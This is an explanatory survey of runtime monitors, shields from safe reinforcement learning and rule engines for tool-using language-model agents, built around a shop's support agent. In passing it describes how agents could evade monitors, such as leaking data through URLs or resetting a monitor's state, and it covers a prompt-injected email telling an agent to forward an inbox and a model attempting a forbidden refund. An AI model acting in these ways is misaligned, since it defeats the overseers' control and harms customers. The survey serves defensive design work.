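A rule can be monitorable under this definition even if a monitor cannot detect every violation. Suppose the shop combines R1 and R3 into a single rule, "no unapproved refunds, and an answer to every request". The combined rule is monitorable because an unapproved refund at any point would show that it had been broken. But the monitor would not report a request that is never answered. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues give a similar example in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* and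 point out that the field has no generally accepted definition. They arrange the competing definitions in a hierarchy, in which weaker guarantees cover more rules. At the weakest level, a monitor only has to avoid wrong verdicts, so one that never gives a verdict qualifies for any rule. Someone buying a monitor for R1 should ask whether it detects every violation, which is a much stronger guarantee.

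For rules like R3, Falcone and colleagues split "not yet known" into "currently true" and "currently false". R3 is currently false whenever a customer is waiting and currently true when the inbox is clear. Aceto and colleagues do not count these labels as verdicts, because later events can reverse them. They also found that the classes of rules Falcone and colleagues called monitorable do not match their own definition of the term. The shop can still use the finer labels to alert staff when the same customer has kept R3 "currently false" since yesterday.

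### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compare monitoring with static analysis and with program rewriting, in which a tool modifies a program before it runs so that it cannot break a rule. They model programs as Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computation, and treat a rule as the set of programs that comply with it.

Static analysis can enforce a rule exactly if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a program complies. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable, because an analyser can try every input the program could read in that time. No such algorithm exists for "The program never writes to the disk's boot sector", so a static analyser has to over-approximate.

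A monitor can enforce the boot-sector rule exactly by stopping the program when it is about to write to the boot sector. Earlier work had equated the rules that monitors can enforce with the co-recursively enumerable (coRE) rules. For a coRE rule, some algorithm eventually detects every program that breaks the rule, but it may run forever on a program that complies. Every decidable rule is coRE, but the boot-sector rule is coRE without being decidable.

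Hamlen and colleagues showed that coRE includes some policies that monitors cannot enforce, because it ignores the effects of a monitor's intervention. Suppose the shop requires the agent to hand unanswered requests to staff before it stops. This rule is a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the agent could break the rule by doing so. A monitor may also detect a violation too late. In the paper's example, a service lends a program a resource that it cannot take back, and the program uses the resource again after promising to stop.

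To exclude such cases, they bring in rewriting. A rewriter R enforces a rule if, for every program M, the new program R(M) complies, and if R(M) behaves equivalently to M whenever M already complied. The rules that monitors can really enforce are those that are both coRE and enforceable by rewriting:

| Method | Rules it can enforce exactly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The decidable rules | Stop within 100 steps |
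| Monitoring | Rules that are both coRE and enforceable by rewriting | Never write to the boot sector |
| Rewriting | A class that matches no level of the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems | Behave as if a secret file did not exist |

Apart from a rule that no program can satisfy, every decidable rule is also enforceable by the other two methods.

Rewriting a program can enforce some rules that a monitor cannot. For example, a rule might require a program to behave exactly as it would if a secret file were absent. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with a run that never took place. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that directory listings omit the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and a program that would have ignored the file behaves as before.

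For an agent, the harness is the natural place for such a change. If staff keep private notes on customers, the shop can make `lookup_order` remove the notes from its result before the model receives it. The agent's reply then cannot depend on the notes unless they reach the model by another route. A monitor that reads every outgoing email would give a much weaker guarantee, because a note could make the agent curt with a customer even if the agent never quotes it.

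Despite these results, static analysis can still be the better choice because it finds a problem before any damage occurs, whereas a monitor may find it late in a run and leave the job half-finished. The comparison also assumes that the monitor can read the program's text. Hamlen and colleagues acknowledge that if the two methods receive different information, each may be able to enforce rules that the other cannot.

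### Why the theorem covers language models

In Schneider's proof, the monitored program is only a set of possible runs, with no assumption about how it picks its next step. It could follow written instructions, toss a coin or use the output of a language model whose input includes a fraudulent email. The theorem therefore applies unchanged to agents. Letting a model choose the path does not make R1 harder to enforce, and R3 cannot be enforced by halting the program, however good the model is.

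Researchers have begun to extend the theory to tool-using agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) develops a theory of runtime safety for them, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places a monitor at the point where an agent invokes its tools. The monitor's rules refer to model calls, messages between agents and tool calls, while older monitors dealt with machine instructions and system calls.

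In one respect, agents are easier to monitor than conventional programs. To block a bad action, a monitor must detect it before it happens. For compiled software, engineers make this possible with hardware traps or by inserting checks into the code. An agent's tool calls need neither, because they have no effect until the harness executes them.

The shop loses knowledge about other runs and the future. With conventional code, engineers can often supplement a monitor with static analysis. Schneider describes prototypes that inserted a security automaton into a program and then removed the checks that analysis showed were unnecessary. An analyst who can't predict the model's choices has to keep a check on every relevant call.

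The monitor also cannot tell that an allowed action will lead to a dead end. If a customer's request can be resolved only by emailing the courier, an agent under R2 should send the email before it looks up the order. If the agent looks up the order first, the monitor allows the lookup because it breaks no rule, then later blocks the email. The agent has complied with R2, but the customer's problem remains unsolved. A shield, which uses a model of the environment to look ahead, can avoid some of these dead ends.

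### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem concerns an ideal monitor. Its guarantee holds for a real monitor only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the agent cannot tamper with it, the rule is decidable, and the trace is accurate.

**Complete mediation** is the requirement that every relevant action pass through the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule's definition of "send" must include them all. If a shop monitors `send_email` but also gives its agent a tool for fetching web pages, the agent can still send out a customer's address by putting it in a URL that it requests.

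Gaps in a monitor's coverage are easy to miss. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls, first claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through the check. The paper withdrew that claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which 43 went through the check. The check did cover all the tool calls, but six paths through lower-level system calls were still open.

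It is also hard to prove that a monitor has no gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate with proven properties, but the proofs assume that every effect reaches the gate. The paper supports this assumption by placing the gate at the single point where the agent framework invokes tools and by scanning the code for calls that bypass it. The scan cannot follow calls chosen at run time or calls inside third-party libraries. A stronger measure is to run the tools on an isolated network, where any outside connection that avoids the gate fails.

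What a monitor can enforce also depends on the agent's tools. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file that the agent has copied from a confidential one. The monitor can follow the copies if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. But if the agent has only a general tool for running shell commands, the monitor receives each command as a string of text and can enforce the rule only approximately. Kairos monitors the input and output of the whole isolated environment, so it doesn't rely on what the agent declares, but it then has to infer what each effect means.

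**Tamper resistance** means that the agent cannot change the monitor's code or its record of the state. An agent that only calls the shop's six tools cannot do this. A code agent might be able to if its programs run in the same process as the harness, because one line could set `records_read` back to `False`. The monitor should therefore run outside the environment where the agent's code runs.

**Decidability** requires that the monitor reach a yes or no for every finite trace. It can do this for "staff have approved this order", but no algorithm can decide "this refund is fair". The shop could ask another language model whether a refund is fair, and would always get an answer, but the monitor would then enforce only the rule that the other model must answer yes. Human approval has the same limitation. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, has a verified core that checks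 that an approval exists and prevents the agent from using it twice, but does not check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

In a **truthful trace**, the recorded events match what happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules that make finer distinctions depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. If the monitor for R1 accepted any message containing "refund approved", a customer could approve their own refund by email. The monitor should accept only the decision that `request_approval` returns, and the harness must get that decision directly from the staff's system.

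## Shields in safe reinforcement learning

A monitor for R2 lets the agent look up an order even when the lookup rules out a necessary email to the courier. To avoid this, the shop needs a shield, which removes actions that could make a later violation unavoidable. Developers compute the shield from a rule and a model of the environment.

Most work on shields comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a learned strategy, which maps situations to actions. Researchers in this field had to make unpredictable software safe years before language models began calling tools. Nobody can tell in advance what a learned strategy will do, and during training the program has to try unfamiliar actions to learn their effects. Penalties for bad outcomes are not enough, because a robot has to crash before it can learn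 from the penalty for crashing.

Training can also leave rare failures behind. For *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 programs to steer a simulated particle past obstacles and examined the five best. None hit anything in 100 random trials, but a neural network verifier found inputs that would make each of them collide. A hundred trials without a collision can only rule out collision rates above about 3%, and a further measurement put the five programs' rates between 0.2% and 0.6%. With a shield, the rate was zero. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action had an overhead of 31 to 40 times. The researchers therefore switched the shield on only for inputs where the verifier could not prove the program safe.

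### From a rule to a game

Researchers first designed shields for conventional control software. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to programs that learn. The method starts from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step".

Suppose the shop gives its agent two more tools. `unlock_record` unlocks a customer record and makes one change to it, and `lock_record` locks it again. The shop requires the agent to lock each record within two steps of unlocking it:

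G(unlock → (X locked ∨ XX locked))

The method also needs an abstraction, a finite model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do but omits details that don't matter to the rule. The detail that matters here is that `lock_record` sometimes fails because the database is busy. We first assume that it never fails twice in a row.

The next step is to turn the rule into an automaton and combine it with the abstraction, much as an analyst combines an automaton for R1 with the agent's graph. Here, though, the product is a two-player game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment then chooses the result, in this case whether a lock call succeeds. The environment is treated as an opponent so that the shield covers the worst case.

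A simple algorithm finds the dangerous states by working backwards from the violation. It repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, some response from the environment leads to a state already on the list:

D₀ = {violated}

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : ∀a ∃e: next(s, a, e) ∈ Dᵢ}

Here a stands for the agent's actions and e for the environment's responses. The algorithm stops when it finds nothing more to add. The states that remain form the winning region W, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. In each state s, the shield allows the actions that are certain to stay in this region:

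allowed(s) = {a : ∀e: next(s, a, e) ∈ W}

The result for the locking rule depends on how often lock calls can fail:

| State | Never two failures in a row | Two failures in a row possible |
|---|---|---|
| Record locked | Safe: any action allowed | Safe: unlocking blocked |
| Unlocked, two steps left | Safe: only locking allowed | Dangerous |
| Unlocked, one step left, last lock call failed | Safe: only locking allowed | Dangerous |
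| Unlocked, one step left, no lock call yet | Dangerous | Dangerous |

If lock calls never fail twice in a row, the agent may unlock a record but must try to lock it immediately, so that it has time for a second attempt. If two calls in a row can fail, the agent might miss the two-step deadline, so the shield forbids unlocking altogether. More generally, if the deadline is n steps and at most k calls in a row can fail, the agent may unlock a record only if n is greater than k. That leaves n − k − 1 steps for other actions.

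A monitor with no model of the environment allows unlocking in both cases. If the agent then sends an email before it tries to lock the record, the monitor allows that too, because one step is left. The lock call fails, and the monitor detects a violation that it can no longer prevent.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the same kind of planning with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, up to two litres flow in per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could fill the tank, although a monitor would detect no violation when the valve opened. The full game has 602 states, and the researchers' program computed the shield in less than a second.

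### Before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the learning program chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the learner, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a restricted list of actions. A post-posed shield works with almost any program, including one that has finished training, but it can slow learning because the rewarded action may not be the one the program chose. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the learner rank several actions, so the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one.

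Both versions have equivalents for language models. A harness can leave `unlock_record` off the list of tools it sends to the model, or reject the call after the model makes it.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded program never breaks the rule during or after training, and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the program did next.

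These results depend on several assumptions:

- The rule is a safety property.
- The abstraction includes everything that the real environment can do.
- The shield receives accurate labels, meaning the facts about the current state that the abstraction refers to.
- The starting state lies in the winning region. If it doesn't, no shield exists.

The researchers also model the real environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If the learner can also observe the shield's state, standard learning algorithms that find the best strategy without a shield also find the best one that the shield permits.

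If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. The researchers call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" reports tests of shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. None of the shielded programs broke its rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shields sped up learning in most of the tests other than Seaquest, where the shield made no difference to the score. In the larger grid world, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for actions the shield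 corrected found the best route.

A shield can also block actions that would make a goal unreachable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review article in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. The shop could handle the courier problem the same way by adding a rule that the agent must email the courier before the run ends if a request calls for it. Under R2, the agent could not send that email after looking up the order, so the shield would block the lookup until the agent had sent it.

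### Accepting some risk

If each lock call fails with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, there is no limit to how many can fail in a row. The shield described so far would then forbid unlocking however generous the deadline. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action's risk with the best available risk. Let val(a) be the probability of a violation after action a if every later choice is as safe as possible, and let optval be the lowest such value among the available actions. The shield allows a if

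δ · val(a) ≤ optval

The developers choose δ between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing.

Suppose the agent has just unlocked a record and has two steps left. If it tries to lock the record immediately, a violation occurs only if two attempts fail, so the risk is 1%. If it sends an email first, only one attempt remains and the risk is 10%. The shield blocks the email with δ = 0.5, since half of 10% is more than 1%, but allows it with δ = 0.1.

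The formula works badly one step earlier, before the agent unlocks the record. The agent's safest choice there is to leave the record alone, which carries no risk. The right-hand side is therefore zero, and the shield blocks unlocking for every δ above zero. The review article describes an alternative that allows an action if the lowest achievable risk over the next h steps is at most a fixed limit ε. With ε = 2%, the agent may unlock the record. But a fixed limit can leave the agent with no permitted action in some states, whereas the comparison with optval always permits the safest one.

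Neither version limits the risk of a whole run. If each unlocking carries a 1% risk of a violation and the shield approves each one separately, the chance of at least one violation in 100 unlockings is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total risk below a given limit and leave unchanged every strategy that already respects the limit.

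The proof uses a small example. Suppose each run begins with one of two equally likely kinds of request, and violations are acceptable in at most half of all runs. For either kind, the agent can follow the rule or take an action that is certain to break it. A strategy that breaks the rule for only one kind, whichever it is, stays within the limit. A shield that does not interfere with either strategy has to allow the violation for both kinds, so it also allows a strategy that breaks the rule every time. The shield observes only the current run, but the limit concerns what the strategy would do across all runs, as with a hyperproperty.

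Heck and colleagues therefore offer compromises. One shield is based on worst-case assumptions about unobserved runs, and in their experiments it was as restrictive as a classical shield. Another is based on best-case assumptions and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third starts strict and allows more actions as it processes records of past runs, always keeping the total risk within the limit, but it may need a very large number of records.

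A small permitted risk is still worthwhile for many purposes. In one of the review's experiments, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings in gusty wind. With no permitted risk, it learned to fly around a building. With risk limits of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, it flew between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls than an unshielded drone, learned faster and earned more reward.

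### Large and partly unknown environments

The number of states in a model grows exponentially with the number of things it tracks. Developers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. In Jansen and colleagues' experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse robots, this made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

Another option is to examine only states that the program could reach soon. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2020) applies this method to a two-player version of Snake. While a snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each turn the snake could take at the end. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case, whereas computing a complete shield in advance for a similar game had taken about six hours. The shielded player won 96% of its games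 and the unshielded player 54%. However, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the shield cannot detect dangers further ahead. The method might suit language-model agents, because the harness could compute the risks while the model is writing its next call.

Sometimes developers have no model of the environment and must learn one from data. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict what happens next and recomputed their shields from its predictions. Their guarantee holds only with high probability, and they collect the first data before they have a model to build a shield from. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on this with a shield that is safe with high confidence throughout learning and becomes less restrictive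 as the data improve.

In other cases the model is known but the shield cannot observe the exact state, so it must allow only actions that are safe in every state that fits the observations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* reports that computing this takes exponential time in the worst case, although solvers handle many practical examples well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that accounts for noisy sensor readings and makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them.

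### Wrong assumptions and moving targets

A shield can fail badly when its model is wrong. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two requirements conflict and the shield has no valid action. A non-adaptive shield that enforced both requirements succeeded in every training run but in none of the test runs where the assumption failed.

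The RepairRL system checks at each step whether the assumptions about the environment still hold. If one fails, RepairRL pauses the program, weakens that assumption and computes a new shield. If no such shield exists, it also weakens the requirements. For the mine, it changed the first requirement to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane", and then succeeded in every test run. In a version of Seaquest where the oxygen ran out faster than expected, RepairRL again succeeded in every run, while fixed shields based on the old model almost always failed.

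These success rates measure compliance with the repaired requirements, not the original ones. That makes sense for a mine, where the repair gives priority to preventing an explosion. But if approvals stopped arriving, the shop would not want a program to weaken R1 so the agent could keep paying refunds. The shop should decide in advance which requirements a repair may change, and require staff approval for changes to the others.

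Requirements can also change during a run in ways that developers anticipated. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) considers a drone that must regularly return to a charging station on a moving vehicle. The vehicle's route is unknown, but its top speed is known. Suppose the vehicle is 100 metres away and can travel at 2 metres per second, and the drone must reach it within 30 seconds. In the worst case, the drone has to cover 160 metres. If it flies at 10 metres per second and the wind can slow it by 2, this takes 20 seconds, so it can explore for a little longer. As the spare time shrinks to zero, the system steers the drone towards the vehicle. The guarantee depends on the limits on the vehicle's speed and the wind's effect, and on a drone that can immediately move in any direction.

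### Simplex and fallback controllers

Georgescu and colleagues trace shielding back to the Simplex architecture, an older design for control systems. It pairs a capable but unreliable controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The capable controller runs the system until just before it would be too late for the simple one to take over safely. A switch then gives the simple one control.

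A shield removes individual actions and lets the program choose among the rest, whereas Simplex takes control away from the program completely. But Simplex's designers need to know only the states from which one particular fallback works, such as landing a drone, instead of the whole winning region, and they need to verify only the fallback and the switch. Some systems check during operation whether to switch. Könighofer and colleagues describe one that tests, in each state it visits, whether the learned strategy will stay safe, and switches to a safe strategy if not.

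For the support agent, the fallback could be a short piece of ordinary code that takes two steps, sending the customer a standard message and passing the request to staff. Each run has at most 15 steps, so the harness would let the model choose the first 13 and then switch to the fallback if the customer still had no answer. If each fallback step might fail once, the harness would have to reserve four steps and switch after 11. Every run would then end with an answer or a handover, provided the shop has not underestimated the number of failures.

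### Testing the assumptions on language-model agents

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the full shield construction to agents that use tools. It uses a language model to translate a company's written manual, such as its rules for booking travel, into temporal logic and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. It then builds a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment determines their outcomes. The resulting shield blocks calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and suggests calls that would bring the task closer to completion.

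The researchers ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs completed it and followed the manual. On airline tasks, the shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 34% to 61%. On banking tasks, Llama 3.1, a much weaker model, improved from 0% to 76%. On retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%.

If the shield's theorem applied fully, no shielded run would break a rule. How close an agent can come to this depends on the environment it works in:

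| Environment | Finite abstraction | Known environment moves | Safe action always available | Accurate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Yes, for most rules | Mostly | Usually, by undoing the change | Yes |
| File system | Yes, unless the agent can run any command | Mostly, if no other program writes to it | Usually, with a snapshot | Mostly |
| Web pages | Only for a fixed set of pages and forms | No, because the site can change | Until the agent submits something | Often need a model's judgement |
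| Conversation | Only a very rough one | No, beyond "anyone may write anything" | Not if a customer is waiting | Need a model's judgement |

**A finite abstraction** is often easier to build than it seems, because it only needs what the rule mentions. R1 concerns approvals and refunds, so the abstraction can leave out customers' names and the wording of their emails. The number of orders is unlimited, but the shield can play a separate small game for each. MENTOR does this for travel routes, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. A rule that limits total refunds to $500 a day needs only 50,001 values, one for each whole number of cents from zero to the limit. A general tool for running shell commands is much harder to model because one command can change thousands of files.

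The environment's possible moves are fairly well known for a database. A call succeeds, fails or times out, and after a timeout the change may or may not have taken effect. But the assumption that lock calls never fail twice in a row would be false in a real outage, and a shield built without it would forbid the agent from unlocking anything. The shop would do better to change the tool so that the database locks the record again automatically.

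For some rules, a very crude model of the environment is enough. A shield for R1 can use a model in which customers may send any message at any time, because the agent can always comply by not paying a refund. On the web, a model this crude restricts the agent much more. If any button might place an order, a shield that forbids unapproved orders has to block every click.

**A safe action is always available** for R1 and R2 because doing nothing breaks neither. The assumption fails when time matters, as it does for an unlocked record or an unanswered customer. It can also fail halfway through a task. An agent that cancels a customer's old booking and then finds the new flight full may have no safe action left. A shield with an accurate model would block the cancellation until the agent had secured the new seat. Passing the problem to staff is a useful fallback only if someone is available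 to deal with it.

Accurate labels are the hardest assumption to meet. The harness can read from a database whether a record is locked, but when a tool returns ordinary text, MENTOR uses another language model to assign it one of a few fixed labels, such as "under 500 km". Anand and colleagues found that small commercial models do this well enough, and that a small open model can learn to. But a wrong label puts the shield in the wrong state of the game, where it may allow a forbidden call without warning. A customer who writes the text being labelled can also try to mislead the model.

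R1 avoids this problem because its labels come from the staff's own system, but a rule about what the agent promises in its emails still has it. MENTOR checks tool calls but not what the agent writes to people, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that require interaction with humans. Most of the support agent's work requires such interaction.

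## Monitors for language-model agents that use tools

MENTOR needs a model of the environment to compute its shield. Most monitors for agents manage without one, and they differ in how much they read before they allow an action:

| Mechanism | What it reads | When it acts | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and sandboxes | The resource a program asks for | When the program asks | No access beyond the limits, on any path |
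| Rules for single calls | The tool's name and arguments | Before the call runs | No call that the rules forbid |
| Rules over history | The trace so far and the proposed call | Before the call runs, or while the model writes it | No forbidden order of calls |
| Predictions | The current state and records of past runs | When the estimated risk passes a limit | An estimate of the risk, under assumptions |
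| Judging models | The call and the surrounding text | Usually before the call runs | Nothing beyond measured error rates |

From top to bottom, the mechanisms can handle subtler requirements, but the last two can no longer rule out a violation.

### Permissions and sandboxes

An operating system's permissions determine which files, network connections and other resources each running program may use. A sandbox tightens these limits for a particular program. The operating system refuses any request outside the limits. The decision does not depend on why the program made the request or what it did earlier.

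These limits are crude, but they apply on every path the program can take. If the shop gives the support agent's tools a database account that can read customer records but not delete them, a bug in a tool can't delete a record through that account. Neither can a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent reads. Sandboxes matter most for code agents, which a tool list does not constrain.

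Permissions alone cannot express R1, because an account either can or can't send money, regardless of what staff have approved. But the shop can keep the payment password out of the agent's environment and give it only to the separate program that checks approvals. The agent then cannot pay a customer without going through the check, which is the complete mediation that a monitor for R1 needs.

All of this depends on the confinement holding. A configuration error can leave gaps in it, as in the tests where Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

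### Rules for single calls

A rule engine checks each tool call against a list of rules that developers can read and edit. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the rule makes the agent ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. R1 might look like this:

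```
rule @refund_needs_approval
trigger issue_refund
check
    !staff_approved
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so when the agent proposes a refund, the engine evaluates `staff_approved` and stops the action if the value is false. The engine can instead ask a person to inspect the action, have the model re-examine its decision, or call another tool, such as `request_approval`.

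The rule is short because most of the logic is in `staff_approved`, which the shop's developers have to write in ordinary code. The function has to look up the approval for this particular order. If it returned "yes" whenever staff had approved any order, the engine would enforce the wrong rule.

In the AgentSpec experiments, rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, every hazardous action by simulated household robots and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios tested. The checks took milliseconds. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules. For the household robots, about 96% of the actions that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous actions. If the engine works correctly, misses like these come from rules that are absent or too narrow.

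AgentSpec allows any call that no rule stops, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any call that no rule allows. An agent may not know at the start which tools it will need, so Progent has a language model write the first rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read emails and send Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which might lead the model to propose a rule that allows the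 forwarding.

Before changing an agent's rules, Progent uses a solver, as Cedar does, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old rules forbid. If there is no such call, the change only restricts the agent further and takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the change needs explicit approval. An attacker who tricks the model therefore can't widen what the agent may do without that approval, although the person who gives it can still make a mistake.

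For the support agent, the rules during a run might be, in simplified notation:

```
allow lookup_order      order_id = 117
allow request_approval  order_id = 117
allow send_email        to = "customer@example.com"
allow issue_refund      order_id = 117     # added after approval
```

At the start of the run the last line is missing, so Progent blocks every refund. Adding the line lets the agent do more, so the change needs approval, and the shop can allow only the staff who decide on refunds to give it. The shop must not set Progent to approve all such changes automatically, because R1 would then depend on the language model again.

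Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained as useful as before, and that only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks on what the agent writes to its user. It also warns that Progent's guarantee is only as good as its rules, and that people easily make mistakes when they write those rules by hand.

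### Rules that use the history

In both of these systems, something outside the rule has to remember that staff approved the refund. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed, builds this memory into the rules. It keeps a trace of each call with its arguments, its output and relevant facts from the tools' own data. In its language, R1 might read:

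```
before(issue_refund(order_id = o1), True,
       r: request_approval(order_id = o2),
       o1 == o2 && output(r) == "granted")
```

The agent must have called `request_approval` for order `o1` and received the answer "granted" before any refund for that order. `True` applies the rule to every refund, and a condition in its place could exempt some.

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula, and uses a solver to check whether the formula can be true. If it can't, the call would break a rule, and Agent-C discards the call before it runs.

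When a model's weights are public, Agent-C can also intervene while the model is still writing, because it can read the probability of each possible next token and return to an earlier point in the text. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and has the model write another. If the finished call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model try a different call.

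Companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 do not reveal all of these probabilities. For these models, Agent-C sends the whole prompt again and asks for a new call, which uses more computing time. If the model runs out of attempts, it receives an error message. With both kinds of model, calls that the solver rejects never run.

In one test, a customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account. The retailer's rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method, which was a credit card, or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still attempted the PayPal refund when it ran without Agent-C. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

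The tests used simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline:

| Model | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |

Agent-C scored 100% on two measures because of its design, and any lower score would have meant a bug in the checker. The modest rise in completed tasks is more informative. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so the extra successes can include runs in which the agent previously broke a rule but now found a permitted way to finish.

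Without a guard, open-weight models followed the rules in 38% of cases on average. The figure was 82% with AgentSpec, 74% with DynaGuard (a language model that checks an agent's output against written rules) and 100% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues object that AgentSpec cannot express rules about the tools' data. But AgentSpec lets developers define their own conditions, so the gap may partly reflect the rules used in the comparison.

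Agent-C also accepts rules such as "after the agent opens a file, it must close it". No monitor can enforce such a rule by blocking calls, for the same reason that it can't enforce R3. Instead, when the model tries to finish, Agent-C ends the run with an error if any required call is outstanding. For the shop, these errors would identify customers who never got an answer so that staff could reply to them.

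### Contracts

An agent sometimes breaks a rule because a system it relied on has failed. If the approvals system returns a decision for the wrong order, the shop needs to repair that system, not the agent. A contract separates such failures from the agent's own by pairing an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For refunds, the assumption might be that the approvals system returns valid decisions, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues no refund before approval.

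Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, turn contracts into automata that check each action. In one of their examples, a contract requires approval for refunds and limits them to $42. If an agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, their system, ContrAgent, rejects the call before any money moves. Contracts can also count calls, so one could allow a single refund per run to prevent an agent from issuing the same approved refund ten times.

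ContrAgent treats a requirement like R3 as pending until the agent meets it. At the end of a run it reminds the agent of anything still pending, and it records a failure if the agent does not act. It also checks the whole set of contracts for conflicts, such as one contract that requires a call and another that forbids it.

The researchers tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which simulates customer service in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The written procedures permit some of the requests and forbid others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the results were:

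| Method | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

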